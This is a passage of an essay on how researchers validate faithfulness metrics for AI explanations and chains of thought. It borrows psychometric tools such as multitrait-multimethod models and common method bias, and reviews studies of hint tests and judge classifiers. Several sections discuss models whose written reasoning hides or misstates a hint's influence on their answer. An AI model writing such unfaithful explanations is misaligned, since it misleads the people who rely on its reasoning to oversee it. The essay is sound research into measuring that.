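Researchers who evaluate AI systems have recently begun to borrow these tools. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that measuring the abilities and behavior of generative AI resembles measuring ideology or democracy in social science. They adapt a four-level framework from political science. The first level is the background concept, the broad set of meanings people attach to a word. The second is the systematized concept, an explicit definition that specifies the observable things the concept causes or consists of. The third level is the instruments, such as classifiers and scoring rules, and the fourth is the measurements they produce.

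The framework separates disagreements about what to measure from disagreements about whether an instrument measures it well. Research on faithfulness has both. The hint test and the filler-token test use different concepts of faithfulness, which a better instrument would not resolve. The differences Young found came from the instrument, because only the hint classifier changed.

Wallach and colleagues think that machine learning researchers often go straight from the background concept to an instrument. Two well-known benchmarks for stereotyping, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, gave only high-level definitions of a stereotype, so crowdworkers had to rely on their own ideas, for instance about whether a true generalization counts. The resulting scores combine different concepts in unknown proportions.

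Convergent and discriminant validity are two of the seven kinds of evidence that Wallach and colleagues recommend. As an example of a discriminant failure, they cite some math benchmark results that correlate with how often particular numbers appear in a model's training data, although mathematical skill should not depend on that frequency. For convergent validity, they ask researchers to compare a new instrument with ones already validated. Faithfulness researchers have no validated instrument, so agreement between two existing metrics is weaker evidence than this definition requires.

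Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, examined how far benchmark designers follow such advice. From 46,114 conference papers, they selected 445 that introduced benchmarks for language models, and 29 expert reviewers coded them. Of these papers, 78.2% defined what they meant to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. These percentages are approximate, since agreement was only moderate when a second reviewer coded 46 of the papers (mean kappa 0.52).

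About half of the papers (53.4%) offered some evidence of construct validity. The reviewers used a broad definition of evidence, which included realistic tasks and arguments that a design captured what users want. Bean and colleagues recommend testing the skills a task requires besides the one it is meant to measure. For example, GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school math problems, also requires reading comprehension and arithmetic, so a low score does not necessarily mean poor reasoning. Measuring those skills separately would help establish discriminant validity.

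*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) has since adapted convergent and discriminant validity to 56 AI benchmarks. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that 35.2% came with a comparison to other benchmarks for similar abilities. Such a comparison can provide evidence of convergent validity, but researchers also need to compare a benchmark with measures of different abilities to find out whether it is measuring something else.

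## How a shared method raises agreement between metrics

Two metrics can agree because both capture faithfulness, or because both respond to the same side effect of the measurement method. In the invented matrix above, the 0.60 correlation between faithfulness and general sensitivity was a warning sign because those are different traits. The same correlation between two faithfulness metrics would look like evidence that both capture faithfulness, even if a shared method produced most of it.

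### Trait, method and error

Suppose that researchers score many explanations with one metric and standardize the scores, so that their mean is 0 and their variance is 1. Each score is then a sum of three parts:

$$X_1 = a_1 T + b_1 M + e_1$$

$T$ is the explanation's faithfulness, $M$ is its tendency to score high or low with this method regardless of its faithfulness, and $e_1$ is random error. $T$ and $M$ are standardized too. The trait loading $a_1$ and the method loading $b_1$ are the weights of $T$ and $M$ in the score.

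Survey researchers use the same model for questionnaires. In *Evaluating the quality of survey and administrative data with generalized multitrait-multimethod models* (2015), $M$ is a bias that differs between respondents but is common to everything measured with the same method. Maul (2013) points out in *Method Effects and the Meaning of Measurement* that such "method factors" vary over people, not over methods. For faithfulness metrics, they vary over explanations. With text corruption, $M$ might be how easily the model changes its answer after any edit. A judge model that gives every explanation one extra point is also biased, but this bias adds nothing to $M$, because adding a constant to all scores doesn't change their correlations.

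Assume that $T$, $M$ and the errors are independent. The variance of the score is then $a_1^2 + b_1^2 + \mathrm{Var}(e_1) = 1$, so $a_1^2$ is the share of variance that comes from faithfulness. The correlation between two standardized scores is the average of their product. Products of independent terms average to zero, which leaves

$$r_{12} = a_1 a_2 + b_1 b_2$$

If the two metrics use unrelated methods, the second term disappears. The following numbers are invented, and compare two weak metrics that share a method with two good metrics that do not:

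| | Weak pair, same method | Good pair, unrelated methods |
|---|---|---|
| Trait loading of each metric | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Method loading of each metric | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Variance due to faithfulness | 9% | 49% |
| Agreement due to faithfulness | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| Agreement due to the shared method | 0.49 | 0 |
| Correlation | 0.58 | 0.49 |

The worse pair agrees more, and about 84% of its agreement comes from the shared method. Reliability doesn't reveal this problem, because repeating a measurement in the same way reproduces both the trait part and the method part. All four metrics therefore have the same reliability, 0.09 + 0.49 = 0.58. Spearman's correction for noise makes the problem worse, because it raises the worse pair's correlation to 1.00 and the better pair's only to 0.84.

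Adding a third metric can also mislead. Suppose a researcher compares the weak pair with one of the good metrics. The good metric correlates with each weak one at only 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, so it looks like the outlier. Using the three-method formula from the previous section, the researcher would estimate that faithfulness accounts for 58% of the variance in each weak metric and 8% in the good one. The true figures are 9% and 49%.

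Schimmack concludes that researchers cannot use correlations between measures with a shared method to examine convergent validity. That is right for high correlations, but a low one can still be informative. If a shared method raises the correlation between two metrics and it is still low, the product of their trait loadings must be small, so at least one of them is a poor measure of faithfulness.

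Real methods are often partly related, and researchers may also want to compare different traits. Podsakoff, MacKenzie and colleagues (2003), in *Common Method Biases in Behavioral Research*, give a more general formula:

$$r_{12} = a_1 a_2\,\rho_T + b_1 b_2\,\rho_M$$

Here $\rho_T$ is the correlation between the two traits and $\rho_M$ is the correlation between the two methods. They fill in the formula with average figures for attitude questionnaires, in which about 30% of the variance comes from the trait and 41% from the method, and the methods correlate at 0.56. Two unrelated attitudes would then appear to correlate at 0.23, and two perfectly correlated attitudes at only 0.52.

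### What faithfulness metrics can share

Many perturbation metrics make similar edits. Language models learn mostly from fluent text, so a review with words missing, or a row of dots where the reasoning should be, is unlike most of their training data. The answer may change because the model handles strange input badly, not because the edit removed a reason it relied on. The early-answering test and the filler-token test both remove reasoning, so a model that is easily thrown off by odd input will seem to depend on its chain of thought in both. Edits to the weights can have similar side effects. Mitsuhashi and colleagues found that unlearning irrelevant text shifts the unlearning scores, which is some evidence of this.

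Metrics that make different edits may still share a readout, often the fall in the probability of the original answer. A researcher could delete a reasoning step from the text, or train the model to unlearn it, and record this fall both times. But probabilities near 0 or 1 are hard to move. If an edit lowers the log-odds of the answer, the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$, by 1, an answer with a probability of 50% drops to 27%, while an answer at 99% drops only to about 97%. The first fall is about 14 times larger. Both metrics will therefore tend to give higher scores on questions where the model was unsure, which raises the agreement between them. Counting changed answers instead doesn't solve this, since an answer at 55% also changes more easily than one at 99%.

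Chain length can also raise agreement between metrics. A chain passes the hard version of the unlearning score if unlearning any one of its steps changes the answer. If each step independently has a 5% chance of changing the answer only through side effects of unlearning, a chain of 5 steps passes by accident 23% of the time, and a chain of 20 steps 64% of the time. A longer chain also has more room to mention a planted hint, and a judge model may rate it as more thorough. All three metrics could then favor long chains.

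The length and confidence of a chain of thought can affect scores from very different methods, so they are not methods in Campbell and Fiske's sense. Choosing dissimilar methods doesn't remove their influence. Researchers have to measure them separately or compare chains of similar length and confidence.

Two scores from one judge model share that judge's tendencies. Podsakoff and colleagues describe a similar problem with human raters, who have their own theories about which traits go together. A judge model that associates tidy reasoning with honest reasoning would rate tidy chains highly on both logic and faithfulness. Replacing the judge but keeping the prompt changes only part of the method, because both judges still follow the same instructions. Sometimes one metric contains another, as when one of Young's hint classifiers is a keyword search and another is a pipeline that includes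 that search.

Different versions of the hint test often use the same planted hints. Suppose half the prompts contain a professor's opinion and half a pattern of black squares. Two classifiers each label 60% of the professor cases and 10% of the black-square cases as acknowledging the hint, but within each type of hint their labels are unrelated. Over all the prompts, the labels still correlate at 0.27. Some of the gap between hints may reflect real differences in faithfulness, but if models often fail to recognize the pattern as a hint, as Parcalabescu and Frank's objection suggests, both classifiers are partly measuring how obvious the hint is. Calculating the correlation separately for each type of hint would remove the effect of hint type.

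An explanation method can also share its procedure with the metric that evaluates it. LIME and comprehensiveness both remove words and measure how the classifier's output changes. This overlap may explain part of LIME's lead over attention weights in the experiments of DeYoung and colleagues. If deleting a word lowers the classifier's confidence for reasons unrelated to the word's meaning, LIME is likely to mark that word as important, and this choice will raise its comprehensiveness score. Replacing the marked words with fluent alternatives would be a more independent test.

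These mechanisms are plausible, but how much they raise agreement has to be measured. A few studies have begun to do this by assessing several traits with each of several methods.

### A validation by agreement

*Distributional Semantics Tracing* (Bhatia, Sripada and colleagues, 2025) relied partly on agreement to validate a faithfulness metric. The paper studies hallucinations, or plausible but false answers. In one example, the prompt describes seeing a trunk in a forest and asks whether it is a car part, and the model answers yes. The paper's tool traces the model's internal activity and produces an explanation, such as that the model ignored the forest and defaulted to the automotive meaning of "trunk".

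Their metric mainly checks whether the explanation cites the input words that most influence the output, and whether following the explanation's logic leads to the correct conclusion. They estimate each word's influence from gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in the input. They also compare the explanation with the model's own chain of thought. On a benchmark of errors in using context, their tool averaged 0.71 on this metric, against 0.59 for the next-best single method.

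To validate the metric, Bhatia and colleagues asked five judge models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to rate 100 explanations from 0 to 10. The judges agreed well (Fleiss' kappa 0.85), and their average rating correlated with the metric at 0.92. These ratings came from language models used in place of people, although the main text describes the test as a validation against human judgments. A human study gave similar results but was small and informal.

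Agreement among the judges is mostly evidence of reliability. All five read the same text and followed the same instructions, so averaging their ratings removes individual quirks but keeps any bias they share.

The correlation of 0.92 is harder to interpret because the judges and the metric share a rubric. One version of the judge prompt lists the metric's components as the criteria, including whether the explanation identifies the most influential words. Another names the criteria differently but still includes relevant evidence and a plausible mechanism. The judge sees no gradients in either version, so it has to guess from the text which words mattered. Jacovi and Goldberg's objection to human ratings therefore applies too. If the metric and the average rating have equal loadings, faithfulness could account for anywhere from 0% to 92% of the variance.

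The result still shows that the metric is not mostly noise and that its scores match what five capable judge models rate as convincing. Some of the agreement may hold across methods, because the metric uses gradients and the judges do not. Correlating the judges' ratings with the gradient component alone would show how much.

Bhatia and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.89 between their tool's explanations and the model's own chains of thought. The explanations come from the model's internal activity and the chains of thought from its written output, so their agreement provides some convergent evidence. But both discuss the same short prompt, and almost any sensible account of the trunk example would mention the forest and the two meanings of the word. A useful control would compare the explanations with another model's chains of thought about the same answers. The chain of thought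 is also a doubtful standard because it may itself be unfaithful. If it is a rationalization, a closely matching explanation may repeat it.

Their sensitivity analysis provides evidence that doesn't depend on agreement with another measure. They took an explanation of the trunk example that scored 10.0 and damaged it in three ways, so they could predict that the score should fall. A version that blamed the wrong word scored 3.33, one that denied there had been any hallucination scored 0.0, and one that gave an irrelevant reason about tree trunks and cars scored 4.35. However, the analysis covers only one explanation, and they designed each change to damage a particular component of the metric, so a lower score was close to guaranteed. The changes also made the explanation less convincing. A stronger test would use many explanations and include false ones that sound as good as the original.

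An explanation method does not always score high on a metric that uses the same technique, so researchers have to check each case. The metric here uses gradients, which might have favored gradient-SHAP, an explanation method that also uses them. But gradient-SHAP averaged only 0.32 on the same benchmark, well below most of the methods that examine internal activity.

### Separating trait from method

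With enough traits and methods, researchers can try to estimate the loadings instead of assuming them. They use confirmatory factor analysis, which searches for the loadings that best reproduce the observed correlations. The most direct version is the correlated-trait correlated-method model. For the score of trait $t$ by method $m$, it uses the equation

$$X_{tm} = a_{tm} T_t + b_{tm} M_m + e_{tm}$$

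In this model, traits can correlate with each other, and so can methods, but traits are independent of methods. Three traits and three methods give nine scores and 36 correlations. The researcher uses these correlations to estimate 18 loadings, three correlations between traits and three between methods. The invented matrix in the previous section has only six correlations for ten unknowns, so it is too small for the model.

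According to Maul, even with larger matrices, estimation often fails to converge or gives an unstable or impossible answer, such as a negative variance. One reason is that the trait and method factors have the same mathematical form and differ only in their pattern of loadings.

A simplified case shows the difficulty. Suppose that all trait loadings equal $a$ and all method loadings equal $b$, and that the matrix contains just three different correlations:

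- 0.40 between scores for the same trait by different methods, so $a^2 + b^2\rho_M = 0.40$
- 0.55 between scores for different traits by the same method, so $a^2\rho_T + b^2 = 0.55$
- 0.20 between scores that share neither, so $a^2\rho_T + b^2\rho_M = 0.20$

There are three equations and four unknowns, so many solutions fit perfectly. Two of them are:

| | Methods unrelated | Traits unrelated |
|---|---|---|
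| Variance due to the trait, $a^2$ | 40% | 20% |
| Variance due to the method, $b^2$ | 35% | 55% |
| Correlation between traits, $\rho_T$ | 0.50 | 0 |
| Correlation between methods, $\rho_M$ | 0 | 0.36 |

The same matrix fits two solutions, and the metrics are twice as valid in one as in the other. Adding more traits and methods with the same loadings would not help tell the solutions apart, because it would only repeat the same three correlations. Real loadings differ, but when they differ little, such solutions are still hard to tell apart from the data.

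Researchers can make estimation easier by assuming that the methods are uncorrelated. In the example, this assumption selects the more favorable solution, in which the trait accounts for 40% of the variance. The assumption would be risky for faithfulness metrics, because editing text and editing internal activity are different methods, but both produce larger effects when the language model has low confidence in its answer. A statistical model that assumes uncorrelated methods would attribute this shared dependence on confidence to the traits.

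In the correlated uniqueness model, each score depends on its trait and an error term, with no method factors. Errors may correlate when the scores come from the same method. These correlations account for shared method variance, but Maul observes that the model offers no formal explanation of why measures with a common method are related. The model also assumes that different methods are uncorrelated, so it can overstate validity in the same way.

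A third approach treats one method as the reference. This can be the method researchers trust most or the one that differs most from the others. Researchers use its true scores to predict the true scores from each other method, and the residual is the method factor. In *Testing for measurement invariance and latent mean differences across methods*, Geiser and colleagues use the example of giftedness in children. They compare a reference battery of ability tests with ratings from the children, their parents and their teachers.

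For faithfulness, the reference could be an experiment in which researchers planted the true reason for the model's answer. The method factor for a judge model would then be the part of its ratings that the experiment does not predict. This is easier to interpret than an abstract method factor, but it defines the trait as whatever the reference measures. If the reference measures only whether a chain of thought mentions a hint, a judge that correctly detects other kinds of unfaithfulness will seem biased.

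The choice of factor model should also depend on the kind of methods involved. *Collapsing factors in multitrait-multimethod models* distinguishes interchangeable methods from structurally different ones, and reports that researchers often choose a model without considering which kind they have. Several similar judge models given the same prompt are close to interchangeable. A judge model and a procedure that edits internal activity are structurally different, and there is little reason to expect equal loadings for them.

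Many faithfulness metrics, such as the hint test, give only yes-or-no labels, but standard factor models assume continuous scores. Researchers can use factor models designed for categorical data, or average each language model's labels over many questions and compare the language models. Averaging gives smoother scores, but a study of 18 language models then has only 18 data points, far too few to estimate 24 unknowns well.

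Some researchers use a simpler check, Harman's single-factor test. They put every measure into one factor analysis and look for a single factor that explains most of what the measures have in common. Podsakoff and colleagues do not recommend this test. Finding several factors doesn't rule out method effects, because a shared method can distort correlations without explaining all of them.

### The size and direction of the effect

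Psychologists and management researchers disagree about how much a shared method matters. A 2003 review by Podsakoff and colleagues cites Cote and Buckley's analysis of 70 multitrait-multimethod studies, which found that systematic error such as method bias made up about 26% of the variance in a typical measure. The figure ranged from 16% in marketing to 31% in education. The review also summarizes studies that compared relationships between variables with and without control for method. One variable explained about 35% of the variance in the other without that control and about 11% with it.

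*Common Method Bias* (Podsakoff, Podsakoff and colleagues, 2024) updated these estimates. Across seven analyses of earlier studies, method accounted for an average of 24% of the variance and the trait for 41%. The review also used 233 correlations from 59 meta-analyses to compare how strongly two measures correlated when one person rated both and when different people rated each. Correlations from a single rater were on average about 1.6 to 2.5 times as large, depending on whether the measures concerned good or bad qualities. The results varied widely, and some single-rater correlations were smaller than those from different raters.

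These ratios don't measure bias alone. An employee's and a manager's ratings may correlate less because each person sees parts of the employee's working life that the other doesn't. The estimates of method variance also come from factor models, which have the weaknesses described above. Still, studies have repeatedly found that ratings correlate more when they come from the same rater, which is good evidence that shared methods often matter.

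In *Method Variance in Organizational Research* (2006), Spector calls the belief that a shared method automatically inflates correlations an urban legend. His earlier study, *Method Variance as an Artifact in Self-Reported Affect and Perceptions at Work* (1987), found little evidence of such bias in questionnaires about feelings and perceptions at work, though he warned that this did not establish that the questionnaires were valid. In the 2006 article, he proposes dropping the term "common method variance" and studying the particular biases that arise when a given method measures a given construct.

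In *A New Perspective on Method Variance* (2019), Spector, Rosen and colleagues developed this into an approach centered on individual measures. Larry Williams, a co-author, also worked on the 2024 review, so the two sides overlap.

Spector's view fits easily into the equations. Instead of one method factor, each metric has loadings on several contaminants, such as the model's sensitivity to edits, its confidence and the length of the chain. If the contaminants are independent of one another and of faithfulness, the correlation between two metrics is

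$$r_{12} = a_1 a_2 + \sum_k b_{1k}\, b_{2k}$$

where $k$ runs over the contaminants. Two metrics can use the same method and share almost no contaminants, or use different methods and share several. Podsakoff and colleagues' 2024 review contains an example of how specific the effects can be. In one analysis, the relationship between helpful behavior at work and performance ratings was 39% larger when both scales had the same number of points. However, neither that analysis nor a later one found that using the same response format strengthened relationships. It would therefore be a mistake to assume that two judge prompts with 0-to-10 scales must inflate agreement, but researchers could easily test this by changing one of the scales.

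The two sides also have common ground on direction, since both Podsakoff reviews accept that method effects can lower a correlation. Suppose that method accounts for the same share $m$ of the variance in two measures. The general formula then becomes

$$r_{12} = (1-m)\,r_0 + m\,\rho_M$$

where $r_0$ is the correlation that the measures would have if researchers could remove the method variance. The observed correlation is a weighted average of $r_0$ and the correlation between the methods. Method effects raise it if $\rho_M$ is larger than $r_0$ and lower it if $\rho_M$ is smaller. For the good pair of metrics above, $r_0$ is 0.54, and their unrelated methods pull the correlation down to 0.49.

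Some faithfulness metrics could disagree because they share a method. Researchers can add mistakes to a model's chain of thought or paraphrase it, then check whether the answer changes. A change counts as faithful in the first test but unfaithful in the second, so a model that changes its answer after almost any edit will look faithful on one and unfaithful on the other, and the method loadings will have opposite signs. If both metrics have trait loadings of 0.7, and their method loadings are 0.5 and −0.5, they correlate at 0.49 − 0.25 = 0.24. A researcher who saw only this correlation might reject two good metrics.

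## Studies that apply several metrics to the same explanations

The most direct way to find out whether two metrics agree is to score the same set of explanations with both and compare the scores. Researchers first did this for image classifiers, several years before chains of thought came into wide use.

### Image and tabular classifiers

A saliency map is a feature attribution that marks how much each pixel of an image contributed to a classifier's output. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) examined the metrics that score these maps. They had no true maps to compare with, so they borrowed reliability statistics from psychometrics. In their analogy, the network is the person taking the tests, each saliency method is a test, and each image is a rater who administers all of them. A reliable metric should rank the saliency methods in a similar order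 on every image.

The study compared four saliency methods with an edge detector, using one network that sorted 10,000 small photographs into ten classes. The edge detector outlines shapes in the photograph without using the network, so any resemblance between its maps and the network's reasoning is a coincidence.

Two of the metrics change up to 100 pixels one after another and record the average fall in the network's confidence. A large fall is good for the metric that starts with the pixels the map marks as most relevant, and a small fall is good for the one that starts with the least relevant. A third metric changes single pixels and correlates each fall in confidence with the relevance the map gave that pixel.

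None of the metrics ranked the saliency methods consistently. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when every image gives the same ranking and 0 when the rankings are random, never rose above 0.48. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable. Without the edge detector the highest value was 0.37, so some of the consistency came from placing the edge detector in the same position each time. The least-relevant-first metric placed it near the top, which is a serious validity problem even for a consistent metric, because the edge detector makes its maps without using the network.

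The metrics also agreed poorly with each other. The table gives the range of correlations over the five kinds of map:

| Pair of metrics | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Most relevant first, with average-colored or random-colored pixels | 0.57 | 0.77 |
| Most relevant first and least relevant first | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Most relevant first and single pixels | 0.00 | 0.34 |
| Least relevant first and single pixels | −0.22 | −0.09 |

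Tomsett and colleagues concluded that the metrics were not measuring the same thing. The correlation of 0.77 between the two deletion orders is probably the worst result in the table, although it may look like an exception. High scores are good on one metric and bad on the other, so the two should correlate negatively if both measure faithfulness. (Tomsett and colleagues do not mention reversing either scale.) A positive correlation means that confidence tends to fall on the same images whether important or unimportant pixels are changed, as would happen if some images were more sensitive to edits in general.

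Better reliability is possible, but it doesn't establish validity. In *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024) joined four photographs into a mosaic, two of them from the class that the saliency map was meant to explain. They then measured how much of the map's positive relevance fell on those two. With one network, alpha reached 0.88 on mosaics of cats and sports cars and 0.71 on a much wider range of classes. But they point out that a map could get a perfect score by marking a single pixel, and the other metrics they built from the same mosaics usually ranked the saliency methods differently.

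In *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics*, Barr, Fatsi and colleagues (2023) compared three metrics on tabular data, such as credit records. For each of five datasets, they generated explanations with three attribution methods, each with four choices of reference point, and added random explanations as a control. They then ranked the explanations with each metric. The first metric perturbs the $k$ features that an explanation marks as most important and measures how much the prediction changes. The second, ablation, perturbs features in order of importance and tracks the model's performance. The third, bottleneck distance, compares the overall shape of each set of explanations with the others and ranks highest the set closest to the rest, without perturbing any features.

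Barr and colleagues found little consensus across the full rankings, but agreement on the top three explanations depended on the method of measurement. The two perturbation metrics put the same three explanations in the same order on all five datasets. Bottleneck distance shared only 4 of its 15 top choices with them, roughly what random picks would give.

This alone doesn't show whether the perturbation metrics measure faithfulness or only share a method, but another of their experiments helps. They took the true explanations of a simple model, whose feature contributions are known, and assigned a growing share of them to the wrong rows of data. The ablation metric's scores got steadily worse, as they should, but the prediction-change metric's scores did not, even though it had produced the same top three. It was also sensitive to its settings. On a dataset of spam emails, three different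 reference points scored best depending on $k$, and random explanations scored better than one of the real ones.

Barr and colleagues acknowledge a different weakness in bottleneck distance. If most candidates are bad, the one closest to the rest will probably be bad too. Choosing a faithfulness metric because it agrees with most other metrics carries the same risk.

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, say that evaluations on the same benchmarks still reach incompatible conclusions about which attribution method is most faithful. They trace much of the disagreement between methods to choices that papers often leave unstated, such as what it means for a feature to be absent.

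### Faithfulness or self-consistency

Parcalabescu and Frank made a similar comparison for natural-language explanations, running existing tests and their own CC-SHAP on 11 open models and five tasks. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the tests often labelled the same chains of thought differently, and that CC-SHAP correlated moderately with the tests that edit text.

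Parcalabescu and Frank concluded that all of these tests, including their own, measure self-consistency rather than faithfulness to a model's inner workings. When researchers plant a hint or corrupt a chain of thought, they compare what the model writes with and without the change. Suppose two models both write "I added the numbers" and give the same answers under every edit, but only one adds while the other recalls a memorized total. All of these tests would give both models the same score, even though only one explanation is true.

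The argument is right that consistency does not establish faithfulness. But psychologists also have only behavior to measure anxiety with, and they can still use it to reject bad accounts of what a test measures. Inconsistency can also show that an explanation is wrong, whatever happened inside the network, as when a model says that age played no part in its answer but the answer changes with age. The unlearning metric edits the weights but still relies partly on behavior, because it ends by checking whether an output changes. The useful question is whether a test's scores ever distinguish faithful explanations from merely consistent ones, which researchers can investigate only when they know something about the true reasoning.

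### Three classifiers, one set of chains

In a March 2026 study, Young changed only the classifier that decides whether a chain of thought acknowledges the hint, and kept the rest of the hint test the same.

The questions were 498 multiple-choice items from two standard benchmarks. Each came with five types of hint toward a wrong answer: an opinion such as a professor's (sycophancy), a supposed earlier answer by the model (consistency), a note in the metadata, grading information, and information obtained unethically. Young ran them on 12 open-weight models from nine families, with between 7 billion and 1 trillion parameters, and kept the 10,276 cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer. Three classifiers then labeled every one of these chains:

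- A regex detector searches for 38 patterns of words, such as "the professor suggested". It labeled 74.4% of the chains faithful.
- A pipeline starts with the same detector and sends the chains without a match to three language models, which vote. It labeled 82.6% faithful.
- A judge model, Claude Sonnet 4, decides whether the chain treats the hint as a reason for the answer. It labeled 69.7% faithful.

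The pipeline and the Sonnet judge gave scores that differed by as much as 30.6 percentage points for a single model. DeepSeek-R1 scored 94.8% with the pipeline and 74.8% with the judge. Chen and colleagues had reported 39% for DeepSeek-R1, but they used different prompts and another version of the model.

The models' rankings also changed with the classifier. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models under the pipeline and seventh under the Sonnet judge, while OLMo-3.1-32B went from ninth to third. Young reports a rank correlation of 0.67 between the pipeline and the Sonnet judge. The same calculation on the published rates gives 0.63 between the regex detector and the Sonnet judge, and 0.99 between the regex detector and the pipeline.

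The correlation of 0.99 between the regex detector and the full pipeline comes mostly from the pipeline's design, so it is weaker evidence of convergent validity than such a high correlation would normally be. The pipeline keeps every match that the regex detector finds, so the two can differ only on the 25.6% of chains without a match. The voting models relabeled about a third of those as faithful, which left 91.8% of all labels identical. Someone who compared only these two classifiers would conclude that the choice of classifier hardly matters.

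With only 12 models, the correlation of 0.67 has a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.90. It also depends heavily on the two models whose ranks changed most, Qwen3.5-27B and OLMo-3.1-32B, and rises to 0.93 without them. Removing the most discordant cases always raises a correlation, so the increase doesn't show that the rankings are reliable, but it does suggest that the classifiers disagree mainly about a few models' writing habits.

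The table compares the pipeline with the Sonnet judge on each type of hint in Young's results. The last column, calculated from Young's counts, shows the highest kappa the two classifiers could have reached given how often each labeled chains faithful.

| Hint | Faithful by pipeline only | Faithful by Sonnet only | Gap in rates (points) | Kappa | Highest possible kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
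| Sycophancy | 883 | 2 | 43.4 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Consistency | 267 | 52 | 33.1 | 0.11 | 0.40 |
| Metadata | 151 | 297 | −9.5 | 0.36 | 0.79 |
| Unethical | 432 | 141 | 9.0 | 0.35 | 0.67 |
| Grader | 313 | 230 | 2.9 | 0.42 | 0.91 |

In one respect, the classifiers' disagreement is more serious for grader hints than for sycophancy hints, although Young treats sycophancy hints as the worst case and grader hints as close to agreement. With sycophancy hints, the pipeline accepted all but two of the 1,097 chains that the Sonnet judge accepted. The judge's standard was stricter, and kappa was about as high as it could be with such different pass rates. With grader hints, the classifiers labeled 543 chains (19%) differently, but the overall pass rates were nearly equal because the disagreements mostly canceled out. A stricter standard can't explain disagreements in both directions, so at least one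 classifier must be making errors or the two must be measuring different things.

### Mentioning a hint and depending on it

Young thinks the classifiers measure different constructs, which he calls mention and dependence. In his example, a chain notes that the professor suggested B, carries out a careful analysis, and reports that the analysis also leads to B. The regex detector labels the chain faithful because it mentions the professor. The Sonnet judge treats the analysis as the real basis for the answer and labels the chain unfaithful because the hint does not appear as a reason.

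Young regards both readings as defensible, but the stricter one is a better measure of faithfulness in this case because it is closer to Jacovi and Goldberg's definition. The model had given a different answer before it saw the hint, so the hint very probably affected its choice. A chain that presents B as the result of independent analysis then misstates how the model reached that answer, even though it names the professor.

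But the Sonnet judge determines whether a chain's text presents the hint as a reason, not whether the answer depended on the hint. The evidence for dependence is that the answer changed in the experiment, and this evidence applies equally to all 10,276 chains. The judge can also be too lenient. In another of Young's examples, it counts a statement that an answer fits the "expected format" as a reference to the metadata. Young had no human labels to check how often such classifications were right.

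In a paper at a computational linguistics conference in July 2026, Zaman and Srivastava object to the hint test. They see it as a test of whether a model reports a known influence, not of whether its explanation matches the computation behind the answer.

They support this with an analysis of how the hint takes effect. Let $x$ be the question, $x_h$ the question with the hint, $c$ the chain written without the hint and $c_h$ the chain written with it. If $p_h$ is the probability of the hinted answer, then

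$$\text{direct effect} = \mathbb{E}\,[\,p_h(x_h, c) - p_h(x, c)\,]$$

$$\text{indirect effect} = \mathbb{E}\,[\,p_h(x, c_h) - p_h(x, c)\,]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over questions. In the invented example of the cooking pot, the experimenter would measure the direct effect by showing the model the professor's remark together with its old chain, which argued for wood. For the indirect effect, the experimenter would remove the remark but keep the new chain, which argues for steel. If steel becomes more likely, the chain itself is carrying some of the professor's influence.

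With the professor hint, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three small models on all three datasets, even though none of these chains mentioned the hint. The direct effect was generally the larger of the two when the hint was in the metadata, and the indirect effect was larger when a pattern of black squares marked the answer. One larger reasoning model, Qwen-3-32B, had a negative indirect effect with metadata hints, meaning its chains made the hinted answer less likely.

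This is good evidence against the claim that such chains are only written after the decision. It is weaker evidence that they are faithful, because an influence can affect the decision through a chain without being stated in it, as may have happened in the one about the pot handle.

Zaman and Srivastava's other evidence is that many chains fail the hint test but pass the filler-token or unlearning test. With the professor hint, the smallest Llama model wrote 68 chains on the StrategyQA dataset that failed the hint test. Of these, 12 passed the filler-token test. The unlearning test applied to 56, and 47 passed. This high combined pass rate is not convergent evidence against the hint test, because almost any chain is eligible to pass one of the other two tests and hardly any can pass both. The filler-token test requires the answer to change without the chain, while the unlearning test requires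 it to stay the same. The counts fit this exactly, since 12 and 56 add up to 68.

Zaman and Srivastava also applied the other tests only to chains that had failed the hint test, so there is no comparison with chains that mention the hint. If chains that mention the hint pass the filler-token test more often than those that don't, the two tests partly agree, and if both groups pass equally often, the tests are unrelated. The published counts are not enough to tell which is true.

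A judge model labeled whether each chain acknowledged the hint, and its labels matched the researchers' own on 80 of 100 chains. However, its precision was 36% and its recall 31%, which implies that 16 of the 100 chains acknowledged the hint and the judge found 5 of them. A judge that always answered "no" would have been right on 84, so the 80% agreement is a poor reason to trust the individual labels. The main result still holds, because Zaman and Srivastava found the same overall pattern when they repeated the filler-token and unlearning tests on chains that contained no words from the hint.

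### When components need not correlate

The metrics in these studies may disagree because they measure one property badly, or because "faithfulness" refers to several properties. The usual rules of convergent validity assume a single property, and psychometrics has a well-known account of when those rules do not apply.

Bollen and Lennox (1991), in *Conventional Wisdom on Measurement*, distinguished between indicators that reflect a construct and indicators that make it up. For a construct $\eta$ and indicators $x_i$, the two models are

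$$x_i = \lambda_i\,\eta + \varepsilon_i \qquad \text{and} \qquad \eta = \sum_i \gamma_i\, x_i + \zeta$$

where $\lambda_i$ and $\gamma_i$ are weights, and $\varepsilon_i$ and $\zeta$ are whatever the model leaves unexplained. In the equation on the left, the construct causes the scores. Anxiety makes people both sweat and worry, so measures of sweating and worry should correlate. In the equation on the right, the indicators produce the construct. Losing a job and getting divorced both add to the stress in a person's life, but people who lose their jobs need not be getting divorced. The two events could be unrelated, or even negatively related, and a stress index should still include both.

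How a researcher should treat a low correlation depends on whether the indicators reflect the construct or form it. If they reflect it, an indicator that doesn't correlate with the others is suspect, and dropping it leaves the construct unchanged. If they form it, dropping one changes what the index means, as leaving divorce out of a measure of life stress would.

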